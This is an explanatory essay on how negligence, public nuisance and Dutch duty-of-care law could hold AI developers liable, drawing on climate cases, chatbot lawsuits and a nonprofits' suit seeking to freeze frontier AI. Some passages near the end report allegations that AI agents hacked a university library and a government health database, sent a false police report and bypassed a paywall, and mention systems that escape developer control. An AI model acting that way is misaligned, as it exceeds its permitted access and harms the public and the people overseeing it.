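In the leading American case on industry custom, two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the east coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the storm warnings that had sent other tugs into shelter. The owners pointed out that most tug companies did not supply receivers, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

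Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. The patient's family could cite other developers' frameworks to show that outside testing is normal, and the developer could not win just by showing that its competitors skip it. This matters because several leading developers have weakened their promises to pause development. Even if not pausing became the industry's practice, a jury could still find it unreasonable.

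Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by their profession's customary practice, and they accept a doctor's use of a recognized minority approach even if most doctors would reject it. Choi suggests that this customary standard may suit AI better, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree. It would help a developer whose framework was unusual but had respectable support. However, AI developers have no licensing system or settled body of professional practice like medicine's, so a court would need persuading to give them the same deference.

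A company's own safety rules are also evidence, but under the general American rule they do not set the standard of care. In 1968 the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules were admissible to show what due care required. But in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's Supreme Court overturned a verdict for a customer who had slipped on a puddle, because the trial judge had told jurors they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself recognized as ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does and should not be penalized for doing so.

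The developer in the ransomware case would argue that a month of outside testing went beyond reasonable care. The strength of that argument would depend partly on how the company had worded its promise. If the framework described the testing as a best practice the company hoped to follow, the argument would be fairly good. If it said the model would be too dangerous to release without the testing, the company would have to explain why it had since changed its mind. Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns companies in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs may reframe language about best practices as a "self-imposed duty". Och recommends that companies adopt realistic policies that they can show they have implemented.

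The version of the framework in force at the time matters most. If the developer strengthened its rules after the patient's death, American evidence law would generally stop the family from using the change to prove negligence. This restriction is meant to avoid discouraging safety improvements.

SB 53 could give a framework more weight in California. The state presumes negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute harms someone the legislature wanted to protect, in a way it wanted to prevent. The family could therefore argue that the developer violated SB 53 by cancelling the testing. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent company trying to obey the law would have done. It could also object that SB 53 is about catastrophic risk. That objection would be much weaker if the ransomware had killed more than 50 people than if it had closed one hospital.

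### Carelessness in a task the company took on

Another rule applies to people who volunteer to protect somebody and do it badly. The usual American statement of it is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. It covers anyone who undertakes to provide a service to another, free or for payment, that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third person. If they perform the service carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they are liable if at least one of the following is true:

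- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person;
- the other party or the third person relied on them.

This seems to fit a broken safety promise, but it has three difficulties. A framework addressed to the general public is not obviously a service to anyone. Cancelling the testing left the patient no worse off than if the developer had never promised it, so it is hard to say that breaking the promise increased the risk. And neither she nor the hospital had relied on the framework.

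California's Supreme Court read the rule cautiously in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998). Women with silicone breast implants had sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for the implants' manufacturer, Dow Corning. The court held that this general research, most of it done years before the implants in question were made, did not amount to undertaking to make the implants safe. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes research on an AI risk does not become responsible for every product that carries that risk.

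The rule is more useful when a developer takes on a specific task for an identifiable customer. Suppose the developer had agreed to watch the hospital's network for AI-driven attacks, and the hospital had dismissed its own night staff as a result. If the developer watched carelessly, the family could show that the developer had provided a service and that the hospital had relied on it. A framework might help prove what the developer had agreed to do, but the undertaking would come from its dealings with the hospital.

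An industry body could also face liability. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington State appeals court held that a swimming-pool trade association owed a duty to a diver who was paralyzed, because it had undertaken to write safety standards and failed to act on a danger it knew about. An association of AI developers that wrote shared testing standards and ignored evidence that they didn't work might face a similar claim.

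### Was the skipped safeguard worth its cost?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, Judge Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Skipping a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

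Suppose the month of testing would have cost the developer $20 million, mostly in delayed sales, and a major ransomware attack causes $2 billion in harm. Experts for both sides agree that the testing would have halved the chance of such an attack, but they disagree about how high that chance was.

| | Family's expert | Developer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack without testing | 4% | 1% |
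| Chance of an attack with testing | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm avoided | $40 million | $10 million |
| Cost of testing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Was skipping it careless? | Yes | No |

The result changes when the initial chance of an attack reaches 2%. At that point, halving the chance avoids an expected loss of $20 million (1% of $2 billion), which equals the cost of doing so. The jury would have little evidence for deciding whether the true chance was above or below 2%, since nobody had released this model before. The attack itself would not settle the question, because unlikely events do happen.

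The framework can help fill this gap. The developer knew more about the costs and the model than anyone else, and when it wrote the framework it apparently thought testing was worthwhile. The developer could answer that it wrote the framework before this model existed, and that the model turned out to be less dangerous than expected. The second claim would be hard to believe if the developer's own evaluations had put the model above its threshold for dangerous cyber capability. But developers rarely express thresholds as numbers, so even if the jury found that a model had crossed one, it could not tell from that whether the chance of an attack was 1% or 4%.

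For larger disasters, the formula becomes very sensitive to small probabilities. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, spending $20 million is justified even if it lowers the probability of that loss by only one in 50,000. No expert can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely. Taken literally, the formula would make a developer negligent for skipping almost any affordable safeguard against catastrophe, if the jury believed the safeguard would have helped a little.

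Juries seldom do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, which lets jurors use common sense but also hindsight. The formula is still a useful guide to what the lawyers will argue about.

### Tracing the harm to one company

The family would have to prove that the gang used this particular model and that the cancelled testing would have prevented the attack. Climate plaintiffs have had a harder time linking harm to a particular defendant, because greenhouse gases from millions of sources mix in the atmosphere.

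Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which had never operated in Peru, for about €17,000, or 0.47% of the cost of protecting his property from a flood. He estimated that RWE was responsible for that share of the world's industrial emissions. He relied on a German property law that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property, so he did not have to prove that RWE had been careless.

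In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim but accepted much of the theory behind it. The judges considered that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate damage in another country, in proportion to its share of emissions. They did not think the distance, the many other emitters, or the government permits for RWE's power stations ruled this out. Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected any water that did arrive to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. The court therefore did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger from the lake.

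Unlike Lliuya, a person already injured by an AI system does not have to prove that harm is likely, although anyone seeking an order before harm occurs still does. The source of the harm can also be easier to identify, because a developer may have a record of who asked its model for what, and when. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, whereas no laboratory could trace a flood in Peru to gas from a particular power station.

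Showing what would have happened otherwise is often harder. RWE's emissions add to warming whatever other companies do, but a gang that one model refuses can try another or hire a programmer, so the developer can argue that the patient would have died anyway. The family also has to show that the outside testers would have found the weakness the gang used, and that the developer would have fixed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a victim may never learn that AI was involved. If the developer had released the model's weights and the gang ran it on its own computers, the developer would have no record of the conversation.

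AI also has no equivalent of RWE's 0.47%. Suppose the gang used models from two developers, both of which had skipped promised safeguards, and nobody could tell which model had written the decisive code. The family could cite *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. Because the victim could not tell whose shot it was, California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. In 1980 the same court went further and let victims of a pregnancy drug recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That solution depended on every manufacturer having sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their filters work, so a court is unlikely to divide responsibility by market share.

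### Criminals who misuse a model

The developer would probably focus on blaming the gang. Choi notes that people usually have no duty to stop others from causing harm, unless they have a special relationship with them or have actively increased the danger. The family would argue that the developer increased the danger by supplying the tool.

Even where a developer has a duty of care, an unforeseeable crime breaks the causal link. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developers will have trouble calling misuse unforeseeable when they and many experts have warned about it. A safety framework makes that argument harder, because the company publishes it to explain how criminals might misuse its models. A framework can therefore count against a developer even if its promises are too vague to show a breach.

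But some states' courts have shielded gun makers from liability for entirely foreseeable crimes, partly because the courts thought liability would be socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who give this example, expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

Two sets of cases about mass shootings raise the issue. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has admitted that it had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over concerning use, and that the shooter then opened another (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Victims and families sued in California, alleging that the company negligently failed to tell the police. The province has also sued there, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360,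 *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

If this is true, some of OpenAI's own employees foresaw the danger, which answers much of the argument about foreseeability. It does not show that OpenAI had a duty to act. The plaintiffs' closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The decision rested on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a court might not treat the relationship between a chatbot's operator and its user the same way. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing separately that they belong in British Columbia. The province's decision to sue in California makes it harder to argue that the province's interests require a trial in British Columbia.

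In the other case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Unlike in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI denies having known of any danger, so a ruling in its favor in Florida would not necessarily help it in the Canadian cases.

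### Purely financial loss

The ransomware would also cause financial losses for people who suffered no injury or property damage, such as the owner of the café opposite the closed hospital. Courts usually reject negligence claims for such losses because liability would have no obvious limit. In 2015, a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2019 that the businesses could not recover purely economic losses.

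The rule against recovering purely economic losses in negligence has exceptions. Choi mentions professional malpractice, some data-breach cases, and a minority of courts that allow such claims if the group of victims is clearly limited. But the restriction is serious for AI. An attack on a payment system could cost an economy billions without damaging property or hurting anyone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm, yet the victims might be unable to recover most of that sum in negligence, even if the company had broken every promise in the framework.

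### What courts have decided about chatbots

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which she alleged had contributed to the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

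The companies had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because the chatbot's output was speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a "mountain" of precedent on their side, in which courts dismissed negligence claims over harmful speech. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She later refused to let the companies appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court therefore reviewed her reasoning, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

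Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubt that it covers AI systems, which generate their own answers.

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. The state has coordinated many of them before a single court in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. MLex reports that lawyers have told the judge there are now at least 50 suits, twice as many as before, alleging that ChatGPT led adults and children to kill or otherwise harm themselves. The original motion to coordinate the cases described eight. Five involved deaths, and four included claims that OpenAI was negligent because it had violated a statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

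One of the five who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old. His parents allege that OpenAI had relaxed its published instructions on how its models should respond to talk of suicide. They are using the company's own rules as evidence of carelessness, although those rules are not part of its safety framework. OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It says that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

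The other rulings have been procedural. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for a few weeks. The same month, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit brought after a man killed his mother and himself, although a similar case was pending in state court. Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law on when federal courts must defer to state courts. Neither judge decided whether OpenAI had been negligent.

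Many of these plaintiffs also claim that the chatbot was a defective product, which can spare them from proving carelessness and so reduce their need for the developer's framework. American courts, however, have often treated software as a service rather than a product. In the European Union, a new product liability law will cover software put on the market from December 9, 2026.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

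*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer's own safety commitments can help prove negligence. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not by what is common, as the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* shows. Developers have acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to safety standards. One widely cited standard, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of an unacceptably risky system. The paper concludes that a developer without such a plan would be liable for the resulting damage, and that many companies already appear to be breaching a duty of care.

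In the tugboat case, Judge Hand decided for himself that a radio was worth having, given how little it cost and how much cargo it could save. He was not enforcing a voluntary standard. A court that followed him could therefore find that a developer should have done more than NIST's framework suggests, or that it could reasonably do less. NIST describes the framework as voluntary and lets companies adapt it. Nobody can sue for negligence until a developer's lack of a plan leads to an injury.

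Wildeford argues more modestly, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that if companies consistently adopt a precaution and experts agree that it works, it becomes an industry best practice, and a court can count skipping it against a company. This describes more accurately how custom works in court. The most useful promises for a plaintiff are therefore those that many developers have made in similar terms. Most large developers now test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, so one that skipped the tests would struggle to defend itself. A developer that broke a promise nobody else had made could argue that its competitors' conduct was also reasonable.

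The main objection is that the law is too unsettled to rely on. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that build general-purpose models, and most rulings since then have been preliminary. Courts can define foreseeability broadly or narrowly to reach the result they think fair. Choi points out that a standard of reasonable care works poorly where experts disagree, and that decades of effort have failed to define reasonable software development. AI safety is at least as contested, and NIST has acknowledged a lack of consensus on how to measure many of the risks.

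Following its own framework doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid liability. Courts normally treat compliance, even with binding rules, as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, unless a legislature decides otherwise, as some proposals to shield compliant developers would require. A jury could find that a developer kept every promise in its framework but was still careless because the promises were inadequate. Negligence law can therefore hold a company with a lax framework liable, which SB 53 mostly cannot do.

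A framework will rarely win a negligence case by itself. But most cases settle, and a plaintiff who can point to a specific broken promise has a better chance of surviving the early motions and obtaining the company's internal records. A developer may prefer to settle before that happens, as the defendants in *Garcia* did after losing on the duty of care. The cost of settling gives other companies a reason to keep their promises, but each settlement also delays a precedent on how much weight courts will give those promises.

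## Could a court order precautions before anyone is harmed?

Nobody can sue for negligence until someone has been injured, which is too late if the injury is a catastrophe. But a Dutch judge can order a company to take care before its carelessness hurts anyone, and judges in the English and American tradition can do something similar about a public nuisance. Climate campaigners have brought both kinds of claim against fossil-fuel companies, and four nonprofits are now using public nuisance law against five AI developers.

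### The unwritten standard of care

Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code makes it unlawful to infringe someone's rights, break a statutory duty, or act against what unwritten law requires of people in society. Lawyers call this last requirement the unwritten standard of care, and judges decide case by case what it requires.

In the leading example, a man delivering Coca-Cola to an Amsterdam café left a cellar hatch open, and a customer on his way to the toilet fell through it. In 1965 the Dutch Supreme Court weighed how likely customers were to be inattentive, how likely that was to lead to an accident, how bad the injuries could be, and how much trouble it would have been to guard the hatch. Natural Justice (2022), a group of environmental lawyers, likens these criteria to Judge Hand's formula for negligence. But Dutch courts can also order people to perform the duties they owe, so a worried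 customer could have asked a judge to order the hatch closed before anyone fell in.

### How a Dutch court arrived at 45%

In 2019 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Royal Dutch Shell, the parent company of the Shell group, together with six other groups and more than 17,000 individuals. In *The verdict* (2021), the Hague District Court ordered the company to cut the group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. No statute set that figure, so the judges derived it from the unwritten standard of care.

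The judges started with Shell's power to affect the danger. The Shell group consisted of about 1,100 companies and emitted more than many countries do. About 85% of its emissions came from other people using its products, mainly by burning them. The judges reasoned that Shell influenced these emissions too, because it decided which kinds of energy to sell.

Human rights treaties bind states, so the claimants could not simply accuse Shell of violating one. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reducing is caring* explains that the court instead used the rights to life and to private and family life to interpret the standard of care. It did the same with two soft-law documents, the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights and the guidelines for multinational companies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The judges took these documents as proof that companies are expected worldwide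 to find out what harm they contribute to and act on it, whatever local law requires.

The percentage came from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which had found that a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C required cutting global emissions by about 45% by 2030. In 2017 the world could still emit about 580 billion tons of carbon dioxide and keep that chance. Three years later it had emitted 120 billion of those tons, and at 40 billion a year the rest would last less than twelve years. The Paris climate agreement, whose temperature goals rest on the panel's work, did not bind Shell, but the judges treated those goals as a standard that practically everyone accepted.

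The weakest step in the judges' reasoning was applying a global figure to a single company. The panel's 45% cut was for worldwide emissions, measured from 2010, and the judges conceded that the panel had not said how to divide it among companies. They applied the same percentage to Shell, measured from 2019. Shell had to achieve the cut in emissions from its own operations and make a serious effort to achieve it in those of its suppliers and customers.

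The judges were stricter about consensus when the claimants asked for more. Milieudefensie wanted a 45% cut without any offsetting, such as planting trees to absorb emissions. The court refused because scientists and governments generally accepted some offsetting.

### What survived the appeal

In November 2024 The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set the order aside. It agreed that Shell has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change, but ruled that a civil court could not set the reduction at 45% "or any other percentage". According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), the obligation applies to all companies, especially those like Shell whose products have contributed to climate change.

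The court treated Shell's own emissions separately from its customers'. Shell had voluntarily set a target of halving the emissions from its operations by 2030, compared with 2016, and was well on the way to meeting it. The judges therefore saw no threatened breach that called for an order.

The judges found no scientific agreement on how much an individual oil and gas company had to cut its customers' emissions. Holding Shell to a global average could even be counterproductive. If Shell sells gas to a power station that previously burned coal, Shell's emissions rise while the world's fall. The court also doubted that the order would work, because Shell could comply by no longer trading fuel that other companies had produced, and another trader would take over the business.

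Nollkaemper, in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, warns against reading the judgment as a ruling that companies have no obligation to reduce emissions. That is correct, but an obligation is of limited use to a claimant if no judge can put it into an order. Milieudefensie argued similarly in its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court that a duty without a target is too weak to bind anyone (Insurance Journal, 2026).

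The Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026. It accepts no new evidence and decides only whether the appeals court applied the law correctly and explained its findings adequately. Both sides filed their last documents in July. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), an independent advisory opinion is expected at the end of 2026 and the judgment in the first half of 2027. Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as a possible date for the judgment.

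Milieudefensie has also started a second case to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*, the group worded its demands to address the appeals court's doubts about effectiveness. Under these demands, for example, Shell could not comply by selling assets to a buyer who would keep using them.

Other European courts have reached different conclusions. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for BMW and Mercedes-Benz in suits over their climate duties, and did not accept that civil courts had a role in setting them. Chambers describes this as the first final judgment on the question from a European country's highest civil court. A month later, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas, according to *Courts Are Doing Their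 Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026).

The French plaintiffs relied on a 2017 statute that requires large French companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. Judges have used the law to make a company improve an inadequate plan. An equivalent law for AI would go further than SB 53, which doesn't let anyone challenge a framework's safeguards as too weak.

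### Smith v. Fonterra

A similar claim is still pending in New Zealand. In 2019 Mike Smith, a Māori elder and climate campaigner, sued seven companies, including the dairy exporter Fonterra, over the threat climate change poses to coastal land and waters that matter to his family and tribe. He accused them of public nuisance, negligence and a new civil wrong of damaging the climate system, and asked for an injunction requiring them to reach net zero emissions by 2030.

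In 2021 the Court of Appeal threw out the whole claim without a trial. It thought that Parliament, not private lawsuits, should deal with a problem to which everybody contributes. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously restored all three parts. A New Zealand judge may strike out a claim only if it is bound to fail, and the Supreme Court was not prepared to say that of Smith's claim before hearing evidence. It did not decide whether the companies owed him anything. It pointed out that nuisance law had dealt with many small polluters before, when nineteenth-century factories and towns jointly fouled rivers. It also found that the country's climate statute had left room for such claims, which implies that Parliament could bar them.

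The High Court then set a trial for 2027. In a country with similar law, a claimant in an AI case could get past an early motion to dismiss by citing the decision. That would be a considerable gain, because plaintiffs whose claims survive usually get access to the defendant's documents. The decision would not help with the harder task of persuading a judge, after a trial, to tell a company how to run its business.

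### What counts as a public nuisance?

Public nuisance law began as a way to deal with blocked roads and foul water. The defendant must have substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares. In California, the interference must also affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Plaintiffs are drawn to public nuisance because a court can order the defendant to remove the source of the problem instead of compensating victims one by one.

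Courts can sometimes order precautions before anyone is harmed. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the state environmental agency's permission. Experts for the village expected the ground to sink and the chemicals to leak or explode. The state's Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, because serious harm was highly probable even if it was not imminent. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, would have accepted a lower probability if the possible harm was severe enough.

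Ryan's approach would suit a claim about AI catastrophe much better than the majority's, since hardly anyone can show that a particular model is highly likely to cause one. But if the imagined harm is large enough, the approach would let almost any probability justify an order, and a judge could close a laboratory because of a frightening story. For this reason, courts have generally required more than a fear of harm.

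Courts also disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. Their liability depended on proof that they had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. They later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of lawful products. The AI plaintiffs have so far had the more favorable precedent, because the nonprofits filed in California, and so did the state, whose case against OpenAI includes a nuisance count.

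### American suits against oil and power companies

In 2004 eight states and New York City asked a federal court to treat the emissions of five power companies as a public nuisance and to order cuts that would grow deeper each year. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). It held that Congress had left no room for judges to set limits under federal nuisance law when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency authority over greenhouse gases. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources for setting such limits.

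Cities and states have since turned to state law, and most now seek money, for example to build sea walls. Many allege that oil companies knew what their products would do to the climate and misled the public to keep selling them. The supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado allowed claims by Honolulu and Boulder to proceed, while trial judges in Maryland and New Jersey dismissed claims by Baltimore and the state of New Jersey.

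The Colorado case has reached the US Supreme Court. The city of Boulder, Boulder County and San Miguel County sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, seeking compensation for climate damage. The justices are considering whether communities can bring such claims under state law, as Donovan describes in *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). The companies argue that only federal law can govern emissions that cross state and national borders.

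A narrow ruling for the oil companies would do little for AI developers, because it would rest on the long history of federal law on interstate pollution and on the Clean Air Act, which have no counterparts in AI. But if the justices say more broadly that one state's courts may not regulate an activity with worldwide effects, developers will quote them in California. An order against training new models would affect users everywhere, much more directly than an award of damages to a Colorado county would.

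### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on November 12, 2026. The four nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and that this violates the UCL. They are asking for a kind of order that American climate plaintiffs have mostly stopped seeking.

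They call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
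- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking is already illegal, and Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits allege that AI agents tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Interference with a police force or a health service fits nuisance law better than an attack that injures only the company whose server was targeted, because it comes closer to interfering with a right that everyone shares. No statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence, however, so the plaintiffs must persuade the judge that trying to develop it is itself a nuisance or an unfair practice.

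They rely mainly on statements by the companies and their leaders to show the future danger. Such statements could matter because the paint makers' knowledge of the danger was essential to their liability in California's lead paint case. But some of the quotations are much stronger evidence than others. Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, months before OpenAI existed, so it is hard to treat as an admission by the company. Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, when SpaceX was not an AI developer.

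Two later statements are more useful. Google DeepMind said in a published paper that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic told investors in its amended registration statement that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The companies made these statements formally and about their own field. Even so, a company may believe that AI could be disastrous without believing that its next model will be. Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" covers the whole future of AI and every developer, so a judge couldn't tell from it how much of that danger an order against Anthropic would remove.

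*California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes two prohibitions the plaintiffs want. The companies could not develop or deploy any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint, or let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. These terms do not fit the evidence very well. The nonprofits say that today's systems are "already autonomously breaking the law", but a freeze would leave those systems running. An order to contain existing agents would match the incidents better, and it would be easier to defend because judges are wary of broad injunctions.

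No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and no court has ruled on the allegations or on whether the nonprofits have standing. Swenson reported that the nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

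OpenAI may argue that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president. It made that argument in an earlier private suit, according to the plaintiff's Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The political question doctrine limits federal courts, and a California judge need not follow it. But the judge may still worry that courts are badly equipped to regulate a whole technology, a concern Justice Ginsburg raised about regulating emissions.

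In September, Florida requested a less drastic order, which would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion is still pending. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. The pause may help the company in court. Shell escaped an order on its own emissions because it was already cutting them, and a judge may see less need to restrain a developer that has already paused training. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for that, so the condition might amount to a ban.

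### A Shell-style claim against a developer

If the developer in the earlier example had cancelled the month of outside testing promised in its safety framework but not yet released the model, a Dutch environmental or consumer group could ask a court in The Hague to forbid the release until the experts had finished. The court could at least consider the request before anyone was hurt, provided it accepted that it had jurisdiction over the developer.

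Much of the reasoning in the 2021 Shell judgment would carry over to a case against an AI developer. A major cyberattack could kill people, so the right to life is relevant. The UN principles and the OECD guidelines apply to technology companies as they do to oil companies. Under the OECD guidelines, companies should also not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The claimants could cite the commitments developers signed in Seoul in place of the Paris agreement. They could also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, signed by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, the accord calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no sanctions or mandatory timetable.

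The framework would provide a standard designed for the individual company, which the Shell claimants lacked. Nobody would have to divide a global figure among developers, because this developer has already said what its own model needs. The framework also shows that the precaution is feasible and that the company once thought it worth the cost.

The developer would reply that the unwritten standard of care reflects what society expects of everyone, and that a company doesn't create a duty by having unusually high ambitions. This reply is weak if most of its competitors also commission outside tests. If only this developer had promised a full month of testing, a judge might require some outside testing but let the company decide how long it lasts. The developer could also amend its framework before the hearing, but it would still have to explain why the danger that justified the testing had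 gone away.

So a claim about one cancelled test might succeed, but it would give the public only limited protection. The experts could finish their month of testing and report that the filters were easy to defeat, and the developer could still release the model. To prevent that, the claimants would have to ask the court to require a safe outcome, and they would then need a specific standard comparable to the 45% emissions cut sought from Shell.

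One possible precaution is a limit on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, and legislators already use thresholds such as 10^26 operations to decide which developers a law covers. But crossing that threshold triggers paperwork requirements, and no body of experts has found that models become dangerous above it or are safe below it. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so any fixed limit would soon be out of date.

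A limit on capability, such as the nonprofits' freeze, addresses what people fear more directly. To enforce it, a judge would need to know what "more capable" means. A new model may be better at programming and worse at biology, or no better at anything but much cheaper to run, which lets a criminal use more copies of it. Agreed tests for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a virus, would be more workable than a general ranking. Developers already run such tests, but they choose the tests and thresholds themselves.

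The most direct equivalent would be a maximum probability of catastrophe, as regulators set for nuclear reactors, but this is where experts disagree most. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, while many others thought the chance was close to zero. These are opinions about the long-term future of the whole field, so a judge could not use them to calculate the danger of one model.

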